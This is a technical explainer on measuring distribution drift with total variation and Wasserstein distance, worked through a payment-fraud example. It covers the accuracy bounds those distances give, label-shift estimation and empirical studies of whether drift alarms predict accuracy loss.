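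The unexplained mass is unsuited to detecting changes in the mix of familiar records. When Asadi drew more records from the common clusters and fewer from the rare ones, MMD scored at least 0.98 on every dataset, and the sliced distance scored between 0.66 and 1.00. On the three datasets where nearly all records stayed inside the clusters, the unexplained mass scored 0.47, 0.17 and 0.01. A score of 0.01 means the reading almost always fell, so an alarm for unusually low values would have caught that shift, but not the one that scored 0.47. For a payment company, the method could reveal a new kind of fraud, but not a growing share of a kind already in the reference data.

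### Images and text

A 32 by 32 pixel image in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers, few of which mean much on their own. A common solution is to convert each image or text into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers from a neural network that gives similar items similar lists. The monitor then compares the embeddings in the two windows. Like binning, converting to embeddings can lower TV but never raise it, so a distance of zero between embeddings does not prove that the images have stayed the same.

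Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an influential early comparison of such methods in *Failing Loudly*. They simulated shifts such as added noise, rotation and the removal of one class in two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They tested either each number separately, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction, or all the numbers jointly, using MMD. They did not test TV or W1 directly. The table shows the share of shifts that each combination detected.

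| Data and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Outputs of an image classifier, separate tests | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.28 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| Embeddings from an untrained network, MMD | 0.43 | 0.61 | Not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell the windows apart | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The best summary was the list of probabilities that an ordinary image classifier assigned to the ten classes. A company that already runs such a model can monitor its outputs at almost no extra cost. The classifier trained to tell the windows apart needed far more images to do well because it had to learn the difference from scratch.

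Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as joint ones. Their result is consistent with the coin example, because none of their shifts was designed to change the relations between the numbers while preserving the distribution of each one. Rotating an image or removing a class is likely to change many of the classifier's outputs individually.

Their method also found a difference between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open. The difference was statistically clear but did not harm the classifier's performance.

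The more recent *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) compares the deployed model's own embeddings of a reference window and a recent window. Both windows must go through the same version of the model, because retraining changes the embeddings even if the data stay the same. After each update, the company has to compute the reference embeddings again, so it must keep the original reference data. The model's embeddings also mainly reflect the information it uses. If a fraud model ignores the text that accompanies a payment, its embeddings will not show a change in that text.

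Privacy rules may prevent a company from storing or reading what users write. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) presents a system for applications built on large language models. The system is already used in a service with hundreds of millions of users. It monitors a structured description of the data instead of the raw text, and calibrates its score with permutations. It can also generate artificial queries that match the current data, using a Chow-Liu tree, a model that links the parts of the description in pairs. The tree keeps the strongest relations between pairs without estimating the probability of every combination, so it is a compromise between treating features separately and modeling their full joint distribution.

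## What a measured shift implies for accuracy

A model's accuracy is the probability of the event that its prediction matches the true label. Total variation (TV) is the largest change in the probability of any event, so a fixed model's accuracy cannot change by more than the TV between the two windows' joint distributions of inputs and labels. If that TV is 0.04, a model that was correct on 98% of payments in the reference window is correct on at least 94% in the current one.

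### The limit from total variation

The company cannot compute the joint TV until the labels arrive, but in two cases it equals a simpler distance. Let p be the probabilities in the reference window and q those in the current window. Under covariate shift, p(y given x) is the same in both windows, so:

TV(X,Y) = ½ Σ_x Σ_y p(y given x) · |p(x) − q(x)| = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)| = TV(X)

The sum over y disappears because the label probabilities for any input add up to 1. Under label shift, p(x given y) doesn't change, so the same steps with x and y exchanged give TV(X,Y) = TV(Y).

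The actual change in accuracy is often much smaller than this limit. Under covariate shift, the model's accuracy on any given input stays the same, so overall accuracy changes only because the mix of inputs changes. The change is at most the TV multiplied by the difference between the model's highest and lowest accuracy across inputs. In the earlier covariate-shift example, the shares of cards, transfers and wallets went from (70%, 20%, 10%) to (50%, 20%, 30%), a TV of 0.20. Suppose the model is right about 99.5% of card payments, 98% of transfers and 97% of wallet payments, and the distribution of amounts within each type stays the same. Accuracy then falls from 98.95% to 98.45%. This fall of 0.5 percentage points equals 0.20 × (0.995 − 0.97), whereas the limit based on TV alone is 20 points.

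The limit on accuracy loss depends on the joint TV of all the inputs. It can't be calculated from a monitor's separate readings for each feature, because two features can each have a TV of 0 while their joint TV is large, as in the coin example. Binning can also make the measured TV lower than the true TV, and sampling noise can make it higher.

### The limit from the Wasserstein distance

W1 limits the change in a model's average loss, where the loss measures how bad a prediction is. For a fraud score between 0 and 1, the loss could be the gap between the score and the label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for honest payments. A fraudulent payment with a score of 0.3 then has a loss of 0.7. The expected loss at a given amount is the average loss over all payments of that amount.

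Suppose that P(Y given X) stays the same and that the expected loss changes by at most L when the amount changes by one euro. The expected loss divided by L is then a 1-Lipschitz function, and by the dual form of W1 its average changes by at most W1. Therefore:

change in average loss ≤ L · W1

If L is 0.0002 per euro and W1 is €7.50, the average loss changes by at most 0.0015.

*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to study what happens when a company replaces a model with one trained on newer data. In its example, a hospital's model is updated with images from another hospital's scanners and must not become worse for the first hospital's patients. The paper requires the loss to vary smoothly with the input for each fixed label. That condition is too weak, because the probability of each label also varies with the input.

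L can be too small if it is calculated with the label held fixed, because the fraud rate may also vary with the amount. Suppose a model gives every payment a score of 0, and 0.2% of €20 payments and 5% of €1,000 payments are fraudulent. If the share of €1,000 payments rises from 10% to 30% and the rest are €20 payments, the average loss rises from 0.0068 to 0.0164. For a fixed label, the loss is the same at every amount, so L would be 0, which would imply that the average loss cannot change. The expected loss, however, rises by 0.048 over the €980 between the two amounts. That slope multiplied by the W1 of €196 equals the actual increase of 0.0096.

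L is also hard to compute for a complicated model. Anjidani and colleagues call the exact value computationally intractable, so they measure the slope of the loss at many held-out examples and take a high percentile, such as the 99th. This gives a reasonable estimate, but their guarantee holds only if the estimate is at least as large as the true L.

### Why accuracy can jump

Accuracy scores each prediction as correct or wrong, so the loss is either 0 or 1. If the model flags every payment of €1,000 or more, it catches a fraud of €1,000 (loss 0) and misses one of €999.99 (loss 1). If all payments near the threshold are frauds, the loss changes by 1 over one cent, so L is 100 per euro. The inequality then gives no useful bound once W1 reaches one cent.

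The jump in expected error at the decision boundary depends on the fraud rate there. If half the payments at the boundary are fraudulent, flagging them is wrong as often as letting them through, so there is no jump. A company that considers a missed fraud much worse than a false alarm might flag payments once the fraud probability reaches 10%. The error rate then jumps from 10% just below the boundary to 90% just above it.

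W1 can still limit the loss of accuracy if few payments lie near the boundary. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model is always wrong in one range of amounts and always right outside it. Under the optimal transport plan, a payment can enter that range only if it starts within some distance w of it or moves farther than w. At most W1/w of the mass can move farther than w, because otherwise the average movement would exceed W1. It follows that:

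rise in error ≤ share of reference payments outside the range but within w of it + W1/w

With a W1 of €2, a w of €100 and 0.5% of payments in the border zone, the error rate can rise by at most 2.5 percentage points. The inequality holds for every w, so the company can use the one that gives the lowest limit.

### When the fraud rate rises

Under label shift with two labels, the change in accuracy is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose the model correctly classifies 60% of frauds and 99% of honest payments, and the fraud rate rises from 1% to 5%. The table gives shares of all payments.

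| | Fraud rate 1% | Fraud rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 0.60% | 3.00% |
| Frauds missed | 0.40% | 2.00% |
| Honest payments flagged | 0.99% | 0.95% |
| Honest payments let through | 98.01% | 94.05% |
| Accuracy | 98.61% | 97.05% |

The TV between the label distributions is 0.04. Accuracy falls by 0.04 × (0.99 − 0.60) = 0.0156, the TV multiplied by the gap between the model's accuracy on frauds and on honest payments. If the two accuracies were equal, this shift would not change overall accuracy.

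*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) has a similar term for any number of classes, which multiplies the absolute change in each class's share by the model's error on that class and sums the results. In this example, the term gives 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0164. This is slightly more than the true rise in error because the term adds the errors avoided when honest payments become rarer, instead of subtracting them. A separate W1 term covers changes in the features.

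Accuracy is a poor summary of the damage in this example. It falls by less than two points while missed frauds increase fivefold. Before the shift, a model that flagged nothing would have been 99% accurate, which is more accurate than the company's model.

TV also limits the change in the share of all payments that are missed frauds, because that share is the probability of an event. It does not limit ratios in the same way. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, rises from 38% to 76% here even though the TV is only 0.04. If the fraud rate instead fell from 5% to 1%, precision would halve while accuracy improved.

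### Estimating the fraud rate without labels

The company sees its model's predictions immediately, and under label shift it can use them to estimate the new fraud rate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates the method with the example of a pneumonia model. The disease affects 0.1% of patients in the training data, but in January the model suddenly predicts it for 5%. The goal is to estimate how common the disease really is by then.

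Their method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each prediction for each true label. Because frauds and honest payments each look the same as before, the model still flags 60% of frauds and 1% of honest payments. If r is the unknown fraud rate, then:

share flagged = 0.60 · r + 0.01 · (1 − r)

At a fraud rate of 1%, the model flags 1.59% of payments. After the shift, the company observes a flag rate of 3.95%. Solving for the fraud rate r gives (0.0395 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01) = 0.05, which is correct. With k labels there are k such equations, and solving them means inverting the confusion matrix.

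The TV between the old and new predictions is 0.0395 − 0.0159 = 0.0236, little more than half the label shift of 0.04. This distance always equals the label shift multiplied by the gap between the flagging rates for frauds and honest payments, which is 0.59 here. A model that flagged 15% of frauds and 5% of honest payments would produce a TV of only 0.004 for the same shift.

IBM's *Output drift evaluation metric* (2025) applies TV to the model's class probabilities instead of its final decisions. Under label shift, the true TV of the fraud scores is at least 0.0236, the TV of the decisions, because each decision depends only on the score. It is at most 0.04, the change in the fraud rate, because the scores for each label keep their distribution. Using the TV of either the scores or the decisions as the change in the fraud rate will therefore usually underestimate that change.

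#### Assumptions and errors of the method

The method requires that the change be a label shift, that every label in the current window also occur in the reference data, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. In the fraud example, the matrix is invertible unless the model flags frauds and honest payments at the same rate. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the shares of the predicted labels change if and only if the shares of the true labels do. An alarm on the predictions then detects label shift even if the model is biased or inaccurate.

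In an experiment on handwritten digits, researchers removed some of the images of the digit five from the reference data. With half the fives gone, a test that compared the outputs of a small neural network detected the shift more often than one that compared the images directly. The output-based test also improved as the network received more training.

Dividing by 0.59 magnifies sampling errors. In a window of 10,000 payments, the standard deviation is 0.19 percentage points for the flagged share and 0.33 for the estimated fraud rate. The rates in the confusion matrix are uncertain too, especially for a rare class. If 10,000 labelled payments include 100 frauds, the measured detection rate could easily be 55% or 65% instead of 60%, which would give an estimated fraud rate of 5.5% or 4.6%. If the model flagged only 0.8% of payments, the formula would give a fraud rate of −0.3%. Lipton and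 colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) proposes confidence regions that include this uncertainty. It puts an interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted share, then uses these intervals to constrain the unknown label shares. In a simplified version, the company might know only that the model flags 50% to 70% of frauds, 0.8% to 1.2% of honest payments and 3.6% to 4.3% of all current payments. The fraud rate could then be between 3.5% and 7.1%.

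*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes maximum likelihood and confusion-matrix methods as the state of the art for estimating label shift. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) distinguishes a hard confusion matrix, built from final decisions, from a soft one, built from predicted probabilities. Lipton and colleagues recommend the soft version when a class is so rare that the model never predicts it.

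A more serious error arises when the change is not a label shift. Suppose the fraud rate stays at 1%, but honest customers begin to make unusual payments and the model flags 2% of them instead of 1%. It then flags 2.58% of all payments, and the formula gives a fraud rate of 2.7%. The company would mistake the extra false alarms for more fraud.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check the label shift assumption without new labels. The company reweights the reference frauds and honest payments so that frauds make up the estimated share, then compares this weighted window with the current one. If the difference is larger than sampling noise can explain, the change was not a pure label shift. Lipton and colleagues compare the windows with the maximum mean discrepancy, but W1 on the amounts would also work because SciPy's function accepts weights. A small difference does not prove that the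 assumption holds, since other changes can produce the same inputs.

### Three cases where the distances mislead

The distances between input distributions can be large when accuracy has not changed, and tiny or zero when accuracy has collapsed. The following examples are deliberately extreme.

A feature can shift a lot without affecting the model's accuracy. The company records the version of its app with every payment, but the model does not use it and fraud does not depend on it. In the reference window, half the payments come from version 6 and half from version 7. After an update, half come from version 8 and half from version 9. TV is 1 and the normed W1 is 4, forty times the common threshold of 0.1, but accuracy stays the same. A feature that the model does use can also shift without affecting accuracy. If the model flags payments of €1,000 or more and every €20 payment becomes €40,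 no prediction changes.

A small shift can reduce accuracy if it moves data across the decision boundary. For example, a model flags all payments of €1,000 or more as fraud. In the reference window, 2% of payments are frauds of exactly €1,000 and the rest are honest payments of €50, so the model makes no mistakes. The fraudsters then reduce their payments to €999.99. W1 is €0.0002 and TV is 0.02. Accuracy falls from 100% to 98%, a drop equal to the TV, because the model now misses every fraud. If €999.99 and €1,000 fall into the same bin, the binned TV is 0.

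Half the payments are transfers, all honest, and half are wallet payments, all fraudulent. A model that has learned this rule is 100% accurate. If the labels then reverse, so that all transfers are fraudulent and all wallet payments are honest, its accuracy falls to 0%. The two types remain equally common, so TV and W1 are both 0 for the inputs, the predictions and the labels, each taken separately. Only the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes, with a TV of 1.

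| Change | TV of inputs | W1 of inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored feature | 1 | 2 versions | Unchanged |
| Move across the boundary | 0.02 | €0.0002 | 100% to 98% |
| Reversed labels | 0 | 0 | 100% to 0% |

None of these cases contradicts the limits. In the first, the limit is loose; in the second, the loss jumps at the boundary; and in the third, P(Y given X) has changed. As *Severe but Harmless* (2026) notes, a detected shift does not necessarily predict a model's error.

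### The same inputs with two explanations

Even a perfect measurement of the input distribution does not determine a model's accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the model, its accuracy on the shifted data can be identified only if the assumptions about the shift determine P(Y given X) uniquely. Assuming covariate shift does this, and so does assuming label shift, but the two assumptions can give different answers for the same inputs.

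In the fraud example, suppose payments come in only two kinds, those the model flags and those it lets through, and the flagged share grows from 1.59% to 3.95%. Under label shift, the fraud rate has risen to 5%. Under covariate shift, each kind keeps its old fraud rate, 37.7% for flagged payments and 0.41% for the others.

| Share of all current payments | If it was label shift | If it was covariate shift |
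|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 5.00% | 1.88% |
| Frauds missed | 2.00% | 0.39% |
| Honest payments flagged | 0.95% | 2.46% |
| Correct predictions | 97.05% | 97.15% |

Accuracy happens to be almost the same in both cases, but the company needs to respond differently to each. Under label shift it misses five times as many frauds as before, while under covariate shift most of the new errors are false alarms. The TV between the inputs is the same in both cases, and so is the W1.

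Collecting more unlabelled payments does not help. They make the estimate of the input distribution more precise but cannot show which of the possible label mechanisms applies (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

Garg and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the model's confidence instead of a distance. They choose a confidence level so that the share of reference data below it equals the model's known error rate. The estimated current error is the share of current data below that same level. Their theorem implies that the estimator must fail for some shifts. For example, if the model makes no errors on the reference data and the labels are then reversed, its confidence does not change, so the estimated error stays at 0 while the true error is 100%.

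### Bounds from domain-adaptation theory

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on one distribution, the source, and used on another, the target. In monitoring, these correspond to the reference and current windows. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that allows for changes in both the inputs and the labels:

current error ≤ reference error + 2 · TV(X) + labelling difference

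The labelling difference is the change in the probability of fraud at each input, averaged over whichever window gives the smaller result. It is 0 under covariate shift and 1 for the reversed labels. The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the error at each input lies between 0 and 1, so its average can change by at most TV. Tian (2024) gives a version without this factor in *Lecture 2*.

Ben-David and colleagues, like Kifer and colleagues, object to TV because it is hard to estimate from samples and covers events that do not matter. In this bound, those are events on which no reasonable model would go wrong. Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace TV with a distance D that depends on a chosen family of models. For any two models in the family, the share of inputs on which they disagree can change between windows, and D is the largest such change over all pairs.

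Suppose the family consists of all rules of the form "flag payments of at least t euros". The rules with limits of €200 and €500 disagree about payments from €200 up to €500. D is therefore the largest change in the share of payments in any such interval, which is the A-distance for intervals that Kifer and colleagues had introduced. The new bound is:

current error ≤ reference error + D + λ

Here λ is the best joint error, the lowest sum of reference error and current error that any single model in the family achieves. The proof compares the deployed model with that best joint model:

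1. If the deployed model is wrong about a current payment, either the best joint model is also wrong or the two disagree. The current error is therefore at most the best joint model's current error plus the current rate of disagreement.
2. The current rate of disagreement is at most the reference rate plus D, by the definition of D.
3. The two models can disagree about a reference payment only if one of them is wrong, so the reference rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their reference errors.
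4. Adding these up gives the deployed model's reference error, D, and the best joint model's errors in both windows, which are λ.

When D is estimated from samples, Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance for noise. For the family of payment limits, at 95% confidence and with 10,000 payments in each window, the allowance is 0.19. With a million payments in each window, it is still 0.023, which is more than the entire loss of accuracy in the label-shift example.

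#### The best joint error

The term λ is the smallest sum of errors that any one model could have across the two windows. When the labels are reversed, a model that is right about a payment in one window is wrong about the same kind of payment in the other. Every model's two errors therefore add up to 1, so λ is 1, and the bound correctly allows the error to rise from 0 to 100%.

Computing λ requires current labels, which the company does not have. Once it has enough labels to estimate λ, it can measure accuracy directly. The inequality is therefore of little use for predicting accuracy. It is more useful for making an assumption explicit, because it shows that an input distance limits the error only to the extent that some simple rule still fits both windows.

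The company also cannot improve the guarantee just by choosing features that look stable. If it removed every input, all input distances, including D, would be 0, but any model would have to treat every payment alike. With fraud rates of 1% and 5%, the best such model would flag nothing, and λ would be 0.06.

#### The Wasserstein version

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, prove a similar bound with W1:

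current error ≤ reference error + 2K · W1 + λ

The models here produce scores between 0 and 1, and K is the most that any score can change per unit of input. Error is the average difference between the score and the true probability of the label, so the bound does not apply when predictions are only marked right or wrong. The factor of 2 appears because the proof compares two models, and the difference between their scores can change by at most 2K per unit of input. The dual form of W1 then gives the middle term. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

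If the fraud score needs at least €2,000 to rise from 0 to 1, K is 0.0005 per euro, and a W1 of €7.50 adds 0.0075 to the bound. If the score can rise from 0 to 1 within one euro, the same W1 adds 15, although the error cannot exceed 1. Shen and colleagues argue that K will not be too large in practice, because developers usually penalise large weights in neural networks. This is plausible, but it does not give the value of K for a particular model.

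The statement of the bound assumes that inputs and labels are related in the same way in both windows. The proof does not use this assumption, because λ accounts for any change in the labels. The bound therefore still holds under concept drift, but the part that the company can measure from inputs may then matter less than the rest.

*Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) had already proved a Wasserstein bound under different conditions on the models. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) extends Shen and colleagues' result to more than two labels and to loss functions other than the absolute gap.

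### Later refinements

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is loose even when nothing has changed. If the best model in the family has an error of 1% and the company uses it, the reference error is 1%, D is 0 and λ is 2%, so the bound is 3% although the model's error is still 1%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the reference error from the bound, leaving 2% plus a small allowance. This requires training the model so that, on the reference inputs, it disagrees with every rule in the family by no more than that rule's own error plus a small tolerance. A company could train its next model this way, but its existing model may not meet the condition. The bound still includes λ, which Stavropoulos notes is unavoidable in the worst case.

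*Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) gives a bound, with no joint-error term, on how much worse a specially trained model is than the best possible one on the new data. Such a bound still requires an assumption linking the old and new labels, because in the reversed-label example the Wasserstein distance between the inputs is 0 and the error is as large as possible.

Another approach is to derive the error from a plausible assumption about the labels. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) considers the reasonably simple labelling rules that agree with the reference labels. If the model has a low error on the current inputs under all of these rules, the paper argues that a low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule. This assumption is risky for payments, because fraudsters look for behaviour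 that the old rules did not cover.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, replace λ with a quantity that a company can estimate once it has some current labels. They point out that the usual labelling difference is undefined where the windows do not overlap. If the reference window contains no payments of €5,000, the company cannot use it to estimate the fraud rate for those payments. They instead use the transport plan between the inputs to match each current payment with similar reference payments, and compare the labels of the matched payments.

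In the earlier four-payment example, the plan matched €20 with €25, €30 with €30, €40 with €45 and €50 with €70. Suppose only the €50 payment was fraudulent in the reference window, and the €45 and €70 payments are fraudulent in the current one. One of the four matched pairs, €40 and €45, has different labels, so the label term is 0.25. Matched payments differ by €7.50 on average, so if the model's score changes by at most 0.005 per euro, the input term is 0.005 × 7.50 = 0.0375. The average gap between score and label therefore rises by at most 0.25 + 0.0375 = 0.2875. Chen and Xia instead use an entropic plan, which blurs the matching slightly and makes it unique.

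Comparing single labels overstates the change when the labels are partly random. If 1% of payments are fraudulent in both windows and nothing in the inputs distinguishes fraudulent payments from legitimate ones, about 2% of matched pairs will have different labels even without drift. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is limited by the error no model could avoid.

In tests, the bound followed the measured error closely on enzyme data and coloured digits, but it was much higher than the error on pictures in different artistic styles. Since the bound needs current labels, its main benefit is to separate the effect of changed inputs from that of changed labels. A company that only wants to know whether its model has become worse can use the labels more directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's average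 loss has risen too far above its reference level, so a shift that leaves the loss unchanged does not count as harmful.

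## Whether drift alarms have predicted a loss of accuracy

In theory, a large shift can leave a model's accuracy unchanged and a tiny one can reduce it sharply, so only experiments can show how often an alarm coincides with a loss of accuracy. Many experiments instead measure whether retraining a model after each alarm helps, which it can do even if the alarms come at the wrong times. None of the studies below compared total variation (TV) with model performance, and only two did so for W1.

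### Retraining after every alarm

Helfstein and Braghetto tested drift detectors based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the Hellinger distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence in *An Empirical Analysis of Data Drift Detection Techniques in Machine Learning Systems* (2024). The last two are closely related to TV because they compare the same bin shares. Ten of the 16 data streams were sensor recordings of flying insects, whose behaviour changes with temperature.

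Each stream was divided into batches of 1,000 to 2,500 records. Two naive Bayes models predicted the labels of each batch and then learned from the true labels. One model kept everything it had learned, while the other started again from the current batch whenever the detector raised an alarm. The table gives some of the results for batches of 1,000. F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), where recall is the share of true cases that the model finds.

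| Stream | Batches | Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarms | Hellinger alarms | F1 without resets | F1 with Kolmogorov-Smirnov resets | F1 with Hellinger resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 45 | 45 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Telescope data | 19 | 19 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| STAGGER (artificial) | 50 | 0 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| SEA (artificial) | 50 | 4 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
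| Insects, abrupt changes | 79 | 43 | 19 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Helfstein and Braghetto conclude that drift detection can significantly improve performance, but their results give little evidence about the timing of the alarms. On the electricity and telescope data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov detector raised an alarm for every batch, so resetting the model after each batch without a detector would have done just as well. In STAGGER, the rule that assigns the labels changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. All 12 Hellinger alarms were therefore false as signs of input drift, yet the resets helped because they removed what the model had learned from the old rule. In the streams with known change points, the alarms did not come specifically at those points.

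Resets also made some scores worse. On the ten insect streams, with batches of 1,000, Kolmogorov-Smirnov resets raised F1 on all ten but lowered AUC, which measures how well the model's scores separate the classes, on nine. Across all 16 streams the average AUC rose from 0.542 to 0.548, but without the telescope data it would have fallen from 0.545 to 0.521. Helfstein and Braghetto had sorted those data by one feature to create drift. With batches of 2,500, resets on the insect stream in the table lowered F1 from 0.42 to 0.37 with Kolmogorov-Smirnov and to 0.29 with Hellinger.

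An extended version, *Evaluating Data Drift Detection and Its Effects on Machine Learning System Performance* (Rocha and Braghetto, 2026), adds artificial streams with input drift at known times. When the drift moved gradually from one feature to another, 80% of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarms were correct and they covered 92% of the drifted batches, compared with 59% and 38% for the Hellinger distance. When all features changed abruptly, all of the Hellinger alarms and half of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarms were correct, and each method found half of the drifted batches. These scores measure how well the methods detected changes in the inputs, not whether the model became worse.

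### The same distance in two monitoring tools

Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja (2024), in *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action*, compared Evidently AI, NannyML and Alibi Detect on two datasets from buildings. One contains carbon dioxide and temperature readings, taken every three minutes, which a neural network uses to predict whether a room is occupied. In May 2021, the ventilation system began to adjust to the air quality, which changed the readings. The other dataset records the heat consumption of a Finnish university building and the outdoor temperature, with one year as the reference and the next two as current data.

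Evidently AI and NannyML both offer W1, but they disagreed on most of the features that Müller and colleagues judged to have drifted.

| Variable | Normed W1 in Evidently AI (alarm at 0.1) | Share of periods with a W1 alarm in NannyML |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.27 | 10% |
| Room temperature | 1.35 | 50% |
| Room occupancy | 0.02 | 0% |
| Heat consumption | 0.26 | 20% |
| Outdoor temperature | 0.19 | 0% |

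Evidently AI compared the whole current window with the reference window. NannyML divided the current data into shorter periods and set its threshold from the variation within the reference data. A reference year contains both summer and winter, so this threshold is probably high for seasonal features. The average outdoor temperature fell only from 6.2°C to 5.6°C, so it is hard to say which tool was right about that variable. Müller and colleagues used charts and averages, rather than a model's errors, to decide which variables had drifted.

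Müller and colleagues compared alarms with accuracy only for the occupancy model and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Accuracy fell below NannyML's limit of 97% in one period, from 9 to 16 June. The test raised an alarm for carbon dioxide in that period and again two periods later, when accuracy was normal. For temperature, it raised alarms just before and just after the fall in accuracy, but not during it. They interpret this as a direct effect of carbon dioxide and an indirect effect of temperature. The evidence is weak, because the test flagged 20% of the periods for each feature, so alarms placed at random would have matched the bad period one time in five.

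### A year of network traffic

Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, tested W1 alongside model performance. Their model identifies which online service a stream of encrypted internet traffic belongs to. They trained it on one week of data from 2022 and followed it for the rest of the year. For each new window, they computed a normalised W1 for every feature and averaged the results, weighting each feature by its importance to the model. They left one copy of the model unchanged and retrained another after each alarm.

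| Averaging | Model | Alarms | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Never retrained | 191 | 0.546 |
| Unweighted | Never retrained | 335 | 0.546 |
| Weighted | Retrained after alarms | 33 | 0.857 |
| Unweighted | Retrained after alarms | 28 | 0.856 |

The weights removed many alarms when the model stayed fixed but made almost no difference to the retrained model's F1. Retraining clearly helped, but Soukup and colleagues do not compare it with 33 retrainings at regular intervals, so the benefit of using W1 to choose when to retrain is unknown.

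In March, F1 dropped sharply just as the drift score peaked. Soukup and colleagues attribute this to a change in the equipment that monitored the network, so the distance detected a harmful change that originated in the measurements. The score also rose every weekend, sometimes almost to the alarm threshold, with no significant effect on performance. Between May and July, the retrained model's F1 fell while the score stayed low. Soukup and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset is complex, but a change in how the features relate to the services would produce the same pattern.

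Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each service also showed that a few services caused much of the drift. Without the 28 least stable services, the retrained model's average F1 rose to 0.91, although it was also retrained 53 times instead of 33.

### A direct test of W1 against error

*Severe but Harmless* measures whether larger distances come with larger errors in models that aren't retrained. It tests Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which forecast a series from its recent history without training on that series. The data come from 1,248 road sensors in three datasets. The study compares weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in another area. The table gives W1 between the raw readings, followed by the change in Chronos-2's average error.

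| Dataset and unit of W1 | Weekends | Off-peak hours | Other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, miles per hour | 4.3, −1.5% | 6.8, −28.3% | 5.5, +18.7% |
| PEMS-BAY, miles per hour | 4.2, −51.4% | 7.4, −52.9% | 3.5, −19.9% |
| LargeST-SD, vehicles per 15 minutes | 55.1, +28.6% | 142.2, −33.7% | 92.6, −26.1% |

In every dataset, W1 was largest for off-peak hours, when the forecasts improved. The largest rise in error, on weekends in LargeST-SD, came with the lowest W1 in that dataset. The rank correlation between W1 and the change in error, averaged over the two models, was −0.47 (p = 0.20). A correlation of −1 would mean that larger distances always came with smaller rises in error. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the difference in means also did not identify the harmful shifts.

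Part of the negative correlation exists because off-peak traffic is easier to predict. When the study instead measured each model's advantage over a simple historical average, the correlation was 0.02. Nine shifts are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but these results don't support using W1 to rank shifts by how much they reduce accuracy.

The result is partly due to the models' design, since they subtract the average of the recent readings and divide by their standard deviation before forecasting. If a sensor starts recording 100 more vehicles in every period, W1 is 100, but the forecasts also rise by 100 and the error stays the same. A fraud model with a fixed limit of €1,000 makes no such adjustment, so the result does not carry over directly to payments. Yet W1 computed on standardised readings was no better at predicting a loss of accuracy, with a correlation of −0.56 across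 the separate results for the two models.

*Severe but Harmless* cites an earlier comparison across separate datasets in which the Wasserstein distance did correlate with the loss of such forecasting models, at above 0.60. The distance may therefore be more useful for judging whether a model suits a new dataset than for ranking changes within one deployment.

### Language models

*The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.93 between the drift of text embeddings and the loss of accuracy in judging whether a text is positive or negative. It tests 26 embedding models and three measures, none of them TV or W1. The drift came from random noise that the researchers injected into the models at 51 levels, while the texts stayed the same. More noise both moves the embeddings and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of movement would give a high correlation. The result is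 therefore weak evidence that drift predicts a loss of accuracy when the model is fixed and its users begin to write differently.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* addresses that situation. Its developers considered TV and Wasserstein but chose the Jensen-Shannon distance for categories, because it reacts strongly when a category appears in only one window. Experts set each feature's weight in the overall score by judging harm rather than measuring it. For instance, they might give users' intentions more weight than the formality of their language.

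### Methods that look for harm directly

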